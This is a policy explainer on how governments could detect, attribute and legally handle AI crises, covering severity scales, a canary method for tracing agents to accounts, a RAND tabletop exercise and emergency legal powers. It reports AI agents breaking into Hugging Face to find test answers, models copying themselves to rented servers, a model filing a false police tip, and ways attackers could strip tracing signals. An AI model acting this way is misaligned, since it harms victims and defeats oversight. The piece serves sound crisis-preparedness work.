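These laws are better suited to helping governments learn from incidents than to raising the alarm. For an alarm, a government needs a faster, less thorough report, such as a phone call to an official on duty within a few hours of the first credible suspicion. The caller could say what the company knows, what it doesn't, and when it will call again. A full report could safely follow in 15 days. PM&C recommends that Australia consider compulsory reporting within a set time, covering "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, and the government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal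 Law Changes* (2026). Much will depend on how long companies have to report and when that period starts.

### Six levels of severity

Officials who learn of an incident have to decide how much of the government to involve. For cyber incidents, the United States has a six-level scale called the Cyber Incident Severity Schema. It is part of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which the government first published in 2016. CISA released a draft update in December 2024, and Matthews summarises the levels in that draft in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

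| Level | Meaning | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unconfirmed or insignificant | A researcher reports that an agent may have tried to enter a government website |
| 1, green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | An agent copies some unpublished health statistics |
| 2, yellow | Could have wider consequences | An agent enters the servers of a company that many software developers rely on |
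| 3, orange | Expected to have a measurable impact on national security, public safety or the economy | Agents stop one city's water treatment for a day |
| 4, red | Severe, with significant consequences expected | Agents stop eleven treatment works and the outage continues |
| 5, black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives | Hospitals across a region are about to run out of water |

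Level 3 is the usual threshold for treating an incident as significant. A Cyber Unified Coordination Group then coordinates the federal response. The FBI leads the investigation, CISA gives the victims technical help, and intelligence officials gather information about the threat.

If the Medicare breach had happened to an American agency, officials would probably have rated it white until September 15, because nobody had confirmed it, and green afterwards. Those ratings would have been correct about the damage. But the breach led to a call between Albanese and OpenAI's chief executive, a government taskforce and a review of whether Australia was ready for AI emergencies. PM&C says the breach mattered less for the damage it did than for the gaps it exposed in Australia's preparations. The American levels measure the likely consequences of the incident itself, so they can miss the importance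 of a warning shot, which matters mainly because of what could happen next time.

Another problem is that the schema combines "unconfirmed" and "insignificant" in one level. The first report that a frontier model has copied itself to rented servers will almost certainly be unconfirmed, so it would start at the same level as a harmless scan of a public website.

The 2016 version also lists an attacker's possible aims, from defacing a website to causing physical damage. This helps officials judge how serious it is when a hacker has entered a power company's network but done nothing yet. It doesn't help much with an agent that nobody instructed to attack. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find answers to a test. An official looking for a hostile purpose would have found none and might have wrongly concluded that the danger was low.

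The schema also doesn't measure whether anyone can still stop an incident. An agent that has spread to servers in four countries and is sitting idle has caused hardly any damage, so it might rate green, even though it gets harder to remove every hour. If it spread to a fifth country tomorrow, its rating would not change, but recovery could go from difficult to impossible.

Officials could keep the existing levels and add a second rating for what the incident suggests about future risk. To set it, they would consider whether anyone could still regain control, and how bad the same behaviour would be in a hospital or with a more capable model. The Medicare breach would score low on damage and fairly high on warning. The second score would be more speculative than the first, and agencies seeking attention or money would be tempted to inflate it. With separate scores, a minister could at least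 see which one is causing the concern.

### When the crisis is a rising rate

Rating incidents individually also fails when there are suddenly many more of them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, after fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the earlier daily rate, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. Most of the 830 might individually rate green, and the schema doesn't combine green incidents into an orange one, however many there are.

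A regulator can notice a change like this quite early if it counts the reports it receives. At 200 reports a month, it would receive about 47 in a normal week. Suppose it had set a trigger at about three times that number, or 140 reports in any seven days. If the October reports had arrived evenly, the total would have passed 140 on the third day.

The number of cyberattacks that companies report is an imperfect measure of how many are happening. A company may take weeks to discover a breach, so a surge in reports can reflect attacks from the month before, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead dozens of its customers to report at once. A surge should therefore trigger an investigation rather than the declaration of a national emergency. Within a day or two, analysts could phone a sample of the companies and ask whether they use the same supplier or were attacked in the same way.

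On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

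Both public warnings came about two months after the activity began. The agencies may have privately alerted some companies earlier, so the dates don't prove the agencies were slow to notice. But a hospital that relied on public announcements would have had no warning for most of the autumn.

The British assessment also casts some doubt on the idea that this was an AI crisis. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all the attacks, the most urgent task is to get people to install updates and use better passwords, and it hardly matters which model the attackers have. The rate still matters because it determines how much time defenders have. A company that could safely wait a month to repair a weakness in the spring might not be able to wait a week in October.

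### False alarms and late ones

A government that reacts to every cluster of failures will often be wrong. In November 2026, the United States had a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to departing flights, disruptions at banks and a security incident involving JPMorgan Chase customers' data, all close together. Officials said there was no evidence that the wider series was coordinated or malicious, though it could easily have looked like a coordinated attack. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Matthews that the events were a mixture of attacks and outages, and that hurried software updates were causing many of the outages. If the President had announced a foreign attack on the first day, that could have done more harm than the failures.

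The AI incidents of 2026 involved the opposite mistake. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on June 27. Staff traced the activity but decided that the test didn't need to stop. Two weeks later, agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI now says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Security teams dismiss many alerts that really are harmless, and the important one is easier to pick out afterwards, but pausing one test for a day would have caused very little disruption.

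Officials need to be surer that a crisis is real before taking a step that would cost more in a false alarm. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *L* is the extra harm from acting late in a real crisis, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real crisis is above *F* / (*F* + *L*). For example, if acting late would cause $20 million in extra harm, calling in a few specialists for the night at a cost of $20,000 is worthwhile when the chance of a real crisis is above about 0.1%. Cutting off a cloud company's servers, which would cost its customers $10 million, is worthwhile only when the chance is above about 33%.

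Early alarms that are easy to raise become less useful if there are so many that people stop reading them. In July an Anthropic model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The submission was marked as spam and never reached the police, which was the right result. But OpenAI's warning about Medicare also arrived through a channel meant for tips from the public, where it waited for the daily check. A dedicated phone line for AI developers, staffed all night, would have separated the two kinds of message without making anyone read more spam. It would also have let Services Australia ask OpenAI its questions on September 10 instead of September 22.

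## Finding out who or what caused it

On the first morning of the water attack, officials know that AI agents have stopped eleven treatment works. They also have a ransom note, but anyone could have sent it. For attribution, they still have to answer four questions:

- Which AI system acted?
- Who was running it?
- Did that person or organisation intend the harm?
- Was a state behind it?

Answering one of these questions may help little with the others. Suppose investigators find that the agents used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model. Anyone can download it, so this would be very weak evidence that the Chinese government was responsible. A Chinese company's agent could also attack foreign waterworks because of a fault, without the company or the Chinese government intending it.

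What responders need to know about the cause depends on the decision they are making. A model company can block an account without knowing who is behind it, while a prosecutor needs to identify a person and a motive. A President considering retaliation needs to know whether a government ordered the attack. Intent also affects the technical response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* calls for automated circuit breakers when a loss of control is accidental and gradual escalation when it is adversarial.

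### Who holds the evidence

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on July 16, 2026, it had recovered more than 17,000 recorded events. It knew that the attackers got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between groups of servers. But it didn't know which model was responsible, or even whether the model was open-weight or hosted (run on a company's own servers). That remained unknown until OpenAI announced five days later that the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

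*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how the evidence is split between the victim and the model company. The victim can see what an agent does but not the account behind it. The model company can see the account and the text passing through the model, but it can't easily tell which of its many sessions is causing harm elsewhere. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

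| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs and the model's written reasoning | The company hosting the model | What the agent was told and what it was trying to do | An attacker who runs the model privately controls these logs |
| Account and payment records | Model companies, cloud companies and banks | A name, a bank card or a billing address | Criminals can use stolen accounts |
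| Computing use | Cloud companies and data centres | Who rented the machines and when they were busy | Heavy use doesn't reveal its purpose |
| Traces in code and network traffic | The victim and its security advisers | The attackers' tools, methods and servers | Attackers can plant false clues |
| Weights and training data | The developer | Whether training or tampering led to the behaviour | Outsiders rarely have access |
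| Intercepted messages and informants | Intelligence agencies | Whether a government gave the order | An agency may be unable to publish its proof |

Most of this evidence belongs to companies, so a government may begin with very little. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives the example of a financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can read the assistant's instructions and logs, but it can't inspect the model. The model's developer can check whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator sees only the assistant's inputs and outputs, so it may have to experiment on a substitute model, and its conclusions will be less certain. In a crisis, a government would start with the same limited access as the regulator and depend on companies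 for more.

Investigators would also have to work quickly. The text an agent is working from may disappear within moments, while logs last longer and training records longer still. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend collecting the most short-lived evidence first. This can conflict with stopping the attack, because switching off a machine erases whatever is in its memory. Developers also update hosted models without announcing it, so an investigator who tests the model a week later may be testing a different version.

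Investigators may need AI to get through the records. Hugging Face used it to analyse the attack in hours instead of days, but safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. A government laboratory could avoid the same delay by having a suitable model ready before a crisis.

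### Tracing an agent to an account

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two halves of the evidence. An authorised body, such as the police, plants a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. In the water attack, engineers could leave a false maintenance note containing the code "RMA-7T4Q19" on a machine that the agents are searching. When an agent reads the note, it sends the text to its model, and the company hosting the model records the code alongside the customer's account. The police then ask model companies to search for the code in their logs from the few minutes when the agent was reading. A match identifies the account, which the company can suspend.

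A careful attacker might use software to remove odd codes before the text reaches the model. For such cases, the researchers put the signal in information the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of subject, layout and style on a web page. If the attacker removes the signal, the agent loses that information too. In the researchers' tests, simple codes worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide, and the subtler signals survived attempts to disguise them.

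The method works only while the agents are still reading, so if they finished their work overnight, it is too late to plant anything. It also requires a hosted model and a company that keeps logs and cooperates. Even a perfect match identifies only an account, which may be stolen.

Ordinary investigations can already trace an incident through platform records, server logs and payments. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual incidents, but they worry that agents can cause incidents faster than investigators in several organisations can reconstruct each one.

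### Why agents and open-weight models make it harder

Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no record with a model company. Some also use models hosted by a company. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that used frontier models alongside models on local machines to find weaknesses and attack them without human help. A model company's logs would have covered only part of that operation. Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers based on Russian comments in the code, and its researchers didn't name a group or a state. Those comments are weak evidence of Russian authorship, since anyone with a chatbot can write them.

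An attack's sophistication also used to help investigators identify who was behind it, because the most sophisticated attacks usually came from governments. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) reports that AI has removed this advantage in skill. Its examples include Chinese undergraduates who ran an operation producing tools for break-ins. The size of an attack is also becoming less informative. *BOSSAI*, an analysis by the security company Acronis, reports that a single operator used 12 agents to target organisations in 11 countries.

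Public reports suggest that it is often difficult to identify the AI model used in an attack. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced a database of attacks since 2023 in which AI use is either stated or credibly suspected. By November 17, the database, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), listed 289 attacks. The published reports didn't name the model in 170 of them (59%). Some investigators may have known the model and kept it private, so the true share of attacks in which the model was unidentified could be lower.

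Agents also make intent harder to establish. Suppose the gang told its agents to "put pressure on" the water companies, and one of them stopped the pumps without being specifically told to. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes sorting an agent's actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started by itself, and those investigators can't classify. Full logs help, but they may still support more than one explanation, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

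With several hundred agents involved, the harmful act may also be the work of more than one. One agent finds a password, another tests it and a third stops the pumps, and any of them could have done the others' work. *HANSARD* (2026) uses the term "attribution laundering" for harm spread over so many interchangeable agents that removing any one would have changed nothing. The paper also points out that the suspected agents produce the records investigators rely on. Investigators therefore need to check an agent's account of its reasons against evidence it couldn't alter, such as the water company's copy of the network traffic.

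Companies sometimes name a state as responsible. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool in September 2025 to try to break into about thirty targets. A commentary in SC Media argued that Anthropic's attribution method deserved scrutiny. Anthropic was well placed to see what the accounts did, but linking an account to a government usually depends on other evidence. Intelligence agencies would need to check such a finding against their own sources before a President acted on it.

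### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has explored what senior officials might do before they knew who or what had caused an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour tabletop exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the President, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run had different participants, who needed no preparation.

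| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The groups were very different. Everyone in the fourth run had government experience, compared with one person out of twelve in the third.

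The exercise began with a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The participants had to discuss possible culprits, decide how to respond and recommend ways to prevent another attack.

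In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew their motives.

In all four runs, participants' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, participants wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks before the agents could spread. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to coordinate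 the defence of both countries' networks.

The two responses that conflict most are confronting China and seeking its help. Hunting terrorists and containing a rogue AI would be different operations, but China could be a partner in both. The President's first diplomatic decision therefore depends most on whether China caused the crisis.

Participants also worried about further attacks, and said that uncertainty about whether more would come would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. This is dangerous because officials would feel the most pressure to strike when they knew the least about whom to strike. A group that recommended mobilising against China in the first turn would need the Chinese government's help a week later.

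### What officials could do without knowing

The participants also looked for no-regret actions. Smith and colleagues list these:

- Strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, such as those for command and communications.
- Isolate data centres that the attackers may have compromised.
- Make plans to neutralise robots, drones and autonomous vehicles that could be dangerous.

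These actions can still cause harm. Isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital that stores its records there. That action might fail Mengesha and colleagues' stricter no-regret rule, which limits side effects, even though it makes sense whichever suspect is responsible. The participants doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of such machines.

Officials should also ask model and cloud companies on the first morning to keep their logs as evidence, because some may be gone by the time there is a suspect. Asking that early takes little effort and doesn't imply that anyone is to blame.

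The exercise can't show that any of these responses would work. Participants discussed their decisions, but no opponent reacted to them, and nobody measured whether a particular action saved lives. The exercise also can't show how likely such an attack is. RAND chose to emphasise loss of control and invited participants to discuss attribution, so their focus on attribution isn't surprising. It also selected participants partly for their work on AI and changed the scenario slightly between runs. Real officials would have more than two hours and could call on their agencies, but they would also be tired and frightened, and might distrust one another.

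More runs would help with some of these problems. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a related RAND exercise about an AI-generated virus, with ten runs and 119 participants. RAND could test whether better attribution changes decisions by giving some groups a fast, reliable answer in the first turn and comparing them with groups that had none. Smith and colleagues suggest providing such a capability in future runs.

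### How sure to be before confronting China

A simple calculation shows how much certainty a President might need. The costs below are invented and have no particular unit.

| Choice | Cost if China did it | Cost if China didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 20 | 80 |
| Cooperate with China | 60 | 10 |

Let *p* be the probability that China is responsible. The expected loss from confronting China is 20*p* + 80(1 − *p*), or 80 − 60*p*. The expected loss from cooperating is 60*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 50*p*. Confrontation is better when 80 − 60*p* is less than 10 + 50*p*, or when *p* is above 70/110 (about 0.64). If *p* were 0.55, China would be the most likely culprit, but cooperating would still be the better choice.

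As with false alarms, the threshold depends on how bad each error would be. Here, confronting an innocent China is worse than cooperating with it by 70 (80 − 10), and cooperating with a guilty China is worse than confronting it by 40 (60 − 20). Officials who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about what to do if they weigh these errors differently.

| Change to the invented costs | New threshold |
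|---|---|
| Confronting an innocent China costs 200 instead of 80, because it could start a war | 0.83 |
| Confronting a guilty China costs 50 instead of 20, because it retaliates | 0.88 |
| Cooperating with a guilty China costs 160 instead of 60, because it attacks again | 0.33 |

Weak evidence can change the decision when the probability is near the threshold. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that the Chinese state is responsible, and then find Chinese-language comments in the agents' code. They guess that Chinese state hackers would leave such comments in 80% of attacks, and that other attackers would plant them in 40%. The probability rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, and confrontation becomes the better choice under the original assumptions. If they had guessed 50% for other attackers, the probability would rise only to 62% and cooperation would still be better, so the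 decision to confront a nuclear power would depend on that guess.

Officials could wait for better evidence, but the attack would continue. Suppose each day of waiting does 4 units of harm, whoever is responsible, and that officials will eventually get a certain answer. At a probability of 50%, their best immediate choice is to cooperate, with an expected harm of 35. A certain answer would let them always choose correctly, which would reduce the expected harm to 15. Five days of waiting would cancel out that reduction of 20, so they should wait only if the answer will take less than five days.

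| Probability that China did it | Best choice now | Expected cost now | Expected cost with a certain answer | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cooperate | 15 | 11 | 1 day |
| 50% | Cooperate | 35 | 15 | 5 days |
| 64% | Either | 42 | 16 | About 6 days |
| 90% | Confront | 26 | 19 | Just under 2 days |

Waiting is most valuable near the threshold, where officials are least sure what to do. But even there, these costs wouldn't justify waiting the week that passed in RAND's scenario. An uncertain clue justifies a much shorter wait. If the officials at 50% expected to learn only whether the code contained Chinese comments, and other attackers would plant such comments 40% of the time, the expected cost would fall from 35 to 33, which would justify waiting half a day.

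The calculation leaves out China's own choices, although China might mobilise because it expects to be blamed. It also omits intermediate options, such as privately asking Beijing for an explanation while putting forces on alert. And it holds the daily harm from waiting fixed, although no-regret actions could reduce it. If isolating the compromised data centres cut that harm from 4 to 2, officials who started at 50% could justify waiting up to ten days for a certain answer instead of five.

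## Deciding who is in charge and what the law allows

The groups responding to the water attack will want incompatible things. The police will want the agents left running for another hour so that investigators can trace them to an account, while the water companies will want the agents' servers shut down immediately. Intelligence officers will prefer no public announcement, but hospitals will need a warning so that they can store water. All of these requests are reasonable, and someone has to choose between them. A government that hasn't decided in advance who that is will spend the first hours of its response working it out.

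The lead institution's job is to bring the right people together, settle disagreements between agencies and get orders signed, so it doesn't have to know the most about AI. That job requires staff on duty at night, authority that other departments accept, and a written plan. Smith and colleagues report that participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a detailed response plan in place before the crisis.

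### Who would lead today

Under the existing US arrangement for serious cyberattacks, the FBI investigates and CISA helps the victims. In the water attack, the Environmental Protection Agency would join them because it is responsible for the water sector. The arrangement would be harder to apply to an AI agent that copied itself to rented servers without being told to, because the FBI might have no suspect and CISA might have no victim asking for help. The government's AI model testers work in the Commerce Department, which doesn't normally run emergency responses.

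President Trump's main order on AI security, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, doesn't name anyone to lead the response to an AI crisis. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to strengthen their own networks and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry find and repair software flaws. Developers may also volunteer to show the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities.

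Those provisions could still help in a crisis, since officials would know something about any model they had already examined. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Because the tests measure cyber abilities, a model unusually good at designing pathogens might never qualify.

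On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Its other members include Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

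A direct line to the President would help in a crisis, and Clayton oversees the agencies that would look for a foreign attacker. But Trump described the group's job as coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, protecting Americans' interests, and consulting companies, infrastructure operators, religious organisations and the public. Those are closer to the duties of a policy council than an emergency command. None of the members named above runs CISA, the FBI or the Commerce Department's testing centre. A Director of National Intelligence also has no general power to give orders to private companies. Unless the White House has settled this privately, Clayton's group and the National Security Council could each reasonably believe it was in charge.

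Britain gives each type of emergency a lead government department, and in the worst cases ministers meet in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, known as COBR. The environment department would lead on the lost water supply, with technical help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The technology department is the obvious candidate to lead on an escaped model because AISI belongs to it. But the National Risk Register has no entry for an escaped model, so no department has to write a worst-case scenario for one.

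In the EU, national governments remain responsible for their own security, and the country that holds the rotating presidency of the EU Council can convene them in a crisis. More than 5,000 people took part in Cyber Europe, a two-day exercise in June 2026 about attacks on railways and shipping. It was the first test of the EU's updated plan for cyber crises and of its Cybersecurity Reserve, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). These arrangements would suit the water attack, whatever model the gang used, but are less suited to an escaped American model that hasn't yet attacked anyone.

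### Australia's proposed plan

Many countries would probably treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident by default. *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, an Open Forum article by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian policy charity Good Ancestors, explains why this could go wrong. Australia defines cyber incidents as events that affect the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon can do so without any system being breached. If a model evades its operator and copies itself, the harm comes from what the model does, and there may be no compromised system to repair.

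When officials mislabel a crisis, they also bring in the wrong people. For a cyber incident in Australia, the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates. AI developers, data-centre operators and AI safety experts are mostly unfamiliar with the country's emergency system. The Medicare breach was a mild example, as staff first handled it as a website flaw.

Grundy and Sadler want the Australian government to add AI incidents as an explicit category in its crisis framework and write a separate plan for them. They say China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. The plan would list possible actions, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back an update or asking computing companies to act, and who may authorise each one. They also want the government to check whether Australia's infrastructure-security law, which includes emergency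 assistance powers, clearly covers large AI computing companies. The plan is an untested proposal from a charity, but its list of who may authorise each action would be useful in any country, because a lead institution can only use powers that somebody legally has.

### The laws a government could use

No American, British or EU law was designed for an AI crisis as a whole. Officials would have to choose among laws about exports, foreign threats, military supplies, civil emergencies and product safety.

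| Law | What allows its use | Main limits | Use on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Export Control Reform Act (2018) | The Commerce Department decides that an export needs a licence | Covers exports and foreign nationals, not Americans' use at home | Order to Anthropic in June 2026 |
| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The President declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | Needs a foreign interest in the property or transaction | Basis of a 2021 order about foreign customers of American cloud companies |
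| US Defense Production Act (1950) | The President needs goods or services for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure | Better at obtaining services than banning them, and most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them | Reports from developers under President Biden |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | An emergency threatens serious damage, the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough | Measures must be proportionate, and they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them | None |
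| EU AI Act (2024) | The Commission considers action against a general-purpose model necessary | Covers models on the EU market, and excludes military and national-security uses | No known order to withdraw a model |

British ministers have never used the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act, even during COVID-19. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models only in August 2026.

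### Ordering a model offline

The US government has done this once, on June 12, 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The models were three days old, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. The suspension was temporary.

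Ten days earlier, Executive Order 14409 had said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) concluded that the administration had then moved to impose such licensing.

The government didn't publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act its most likely basis. The Act lets Commerce inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chip technology to China, but had never used one so broadly.

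It isn't clear that the law reaches this far. A model's weights are technology that a company could export, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer abroad types a question. Rozenshtein points out that export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them. He still finds the legal theory plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology.

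This would be an unreliable way to cut off access in an emergency, even if the courts accepted it. The order stopped American users only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A company that checked every customer's nationality could obey a similar order and still serve an American gang.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a company that refuses. Such an order could remove an American model from the European market but wouldn't stop it running in the United States. It would also take the model away from Europeans who were using it for defence. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) urge the EU, for strategic reasons, to depend less on American frontier models, and a crisis of this kind would be one such reason.

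Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can. But ministers would have to write them during the crisis, and a British order would be hard to enforce against servers in California. TIME reported in November 2025 that a London think tank considered the government's emergency powers inadequate for an AI disaster. The think tank wanted officials to be able to restrict public access to models and compel technology companies to share information.

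### Information, cloud servers and buildings

American police can already require communications and cloud companies to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order, though it is less clear when that law covers an AI company. Preserved records can help police find a culprit, but the law doesn't require a developer to explain what its model can do or whether engineers can still control it.

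President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety-test results to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and its replacement in this area is voluntary. A President could try using the Act again, but lawyers would have to draft the demand and might have to defend it in court. The EU has a more direct power, because the Commission can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models itself.

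The President could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to make American cloud companies cut off a foreign gang that rents their servers. The law fits an escaped American model much less well, because there might be no foreign person or property involved if the model opened its accounts with stolen American bank cards. Under the Defense Production Act, the government could make a cloud company put government work first, for example by reserving computers to analyse the attack. That Act would be a doubtful basis for making the company disconnect a customer.

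In the EU, national cybersecurity authorities can give cloud companies and data centres binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. TechRound describes a proposed amendment in Britain that is more specific to AI. It would let the government order data centres to shut down, require them to have the technical means to comply, and make their operators take part in emergency exercises. Operators would receive notice where possible and could challenge an order in the High Court.

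Taking over a data centre is legally hardest in the United States. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act let Presidents requisition property until Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The Communications Act lets the President take control of wire communication facilities in a war or under threat of war, but nobody knows whether a court would count an AI data centre as one. In Britain, emergency regulations can explicitly authorise requisition. Neither country is known to have seized an AI company's facilities. A government that did so would still need the company's engineers to run them.

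### The proposals for new powers

Since the summer, legislators, a state government and an AI company have all proposed new rules. None has become law.

| Proposal | What it would add | Threshold for action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations (November 2026) | State power to order an immediate shutdown, and to cap AI that designs its own successors | An "emergency" | Advice to the governor |
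| Amodei's outline (November 2026) | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the pace of development | Depends on the results of tests | Essay |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | A court could block a model at the government's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Draft under revision |
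| FRONTIER Act (July 2026, since updated) | Federal oversight of developers, with independent evaluation and incident reports | Defines catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", with similar figures | In House committees |
| SAFE AI Act (November 2026) | Targeted emergency power to stop a model | "Serious and immediate danger" | Outline |

California's version gives the executive the most freedom. Companies would also have to prepare shutdown procedures and have them verified, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This would help officials more than a shutdown power alone, since an order to switch off a model is useless if the company has never worked out how to do it. The state's emergency-services office helped with the recommendations. The governor-elect intends to work on them with the legislature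 from January, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), focuses mainly on slowing AI development before a crisis. He proposes speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The government could also block risky training. The wait would give evaluators time to find a danger, but it wouldn't help against a model that had already escaped.

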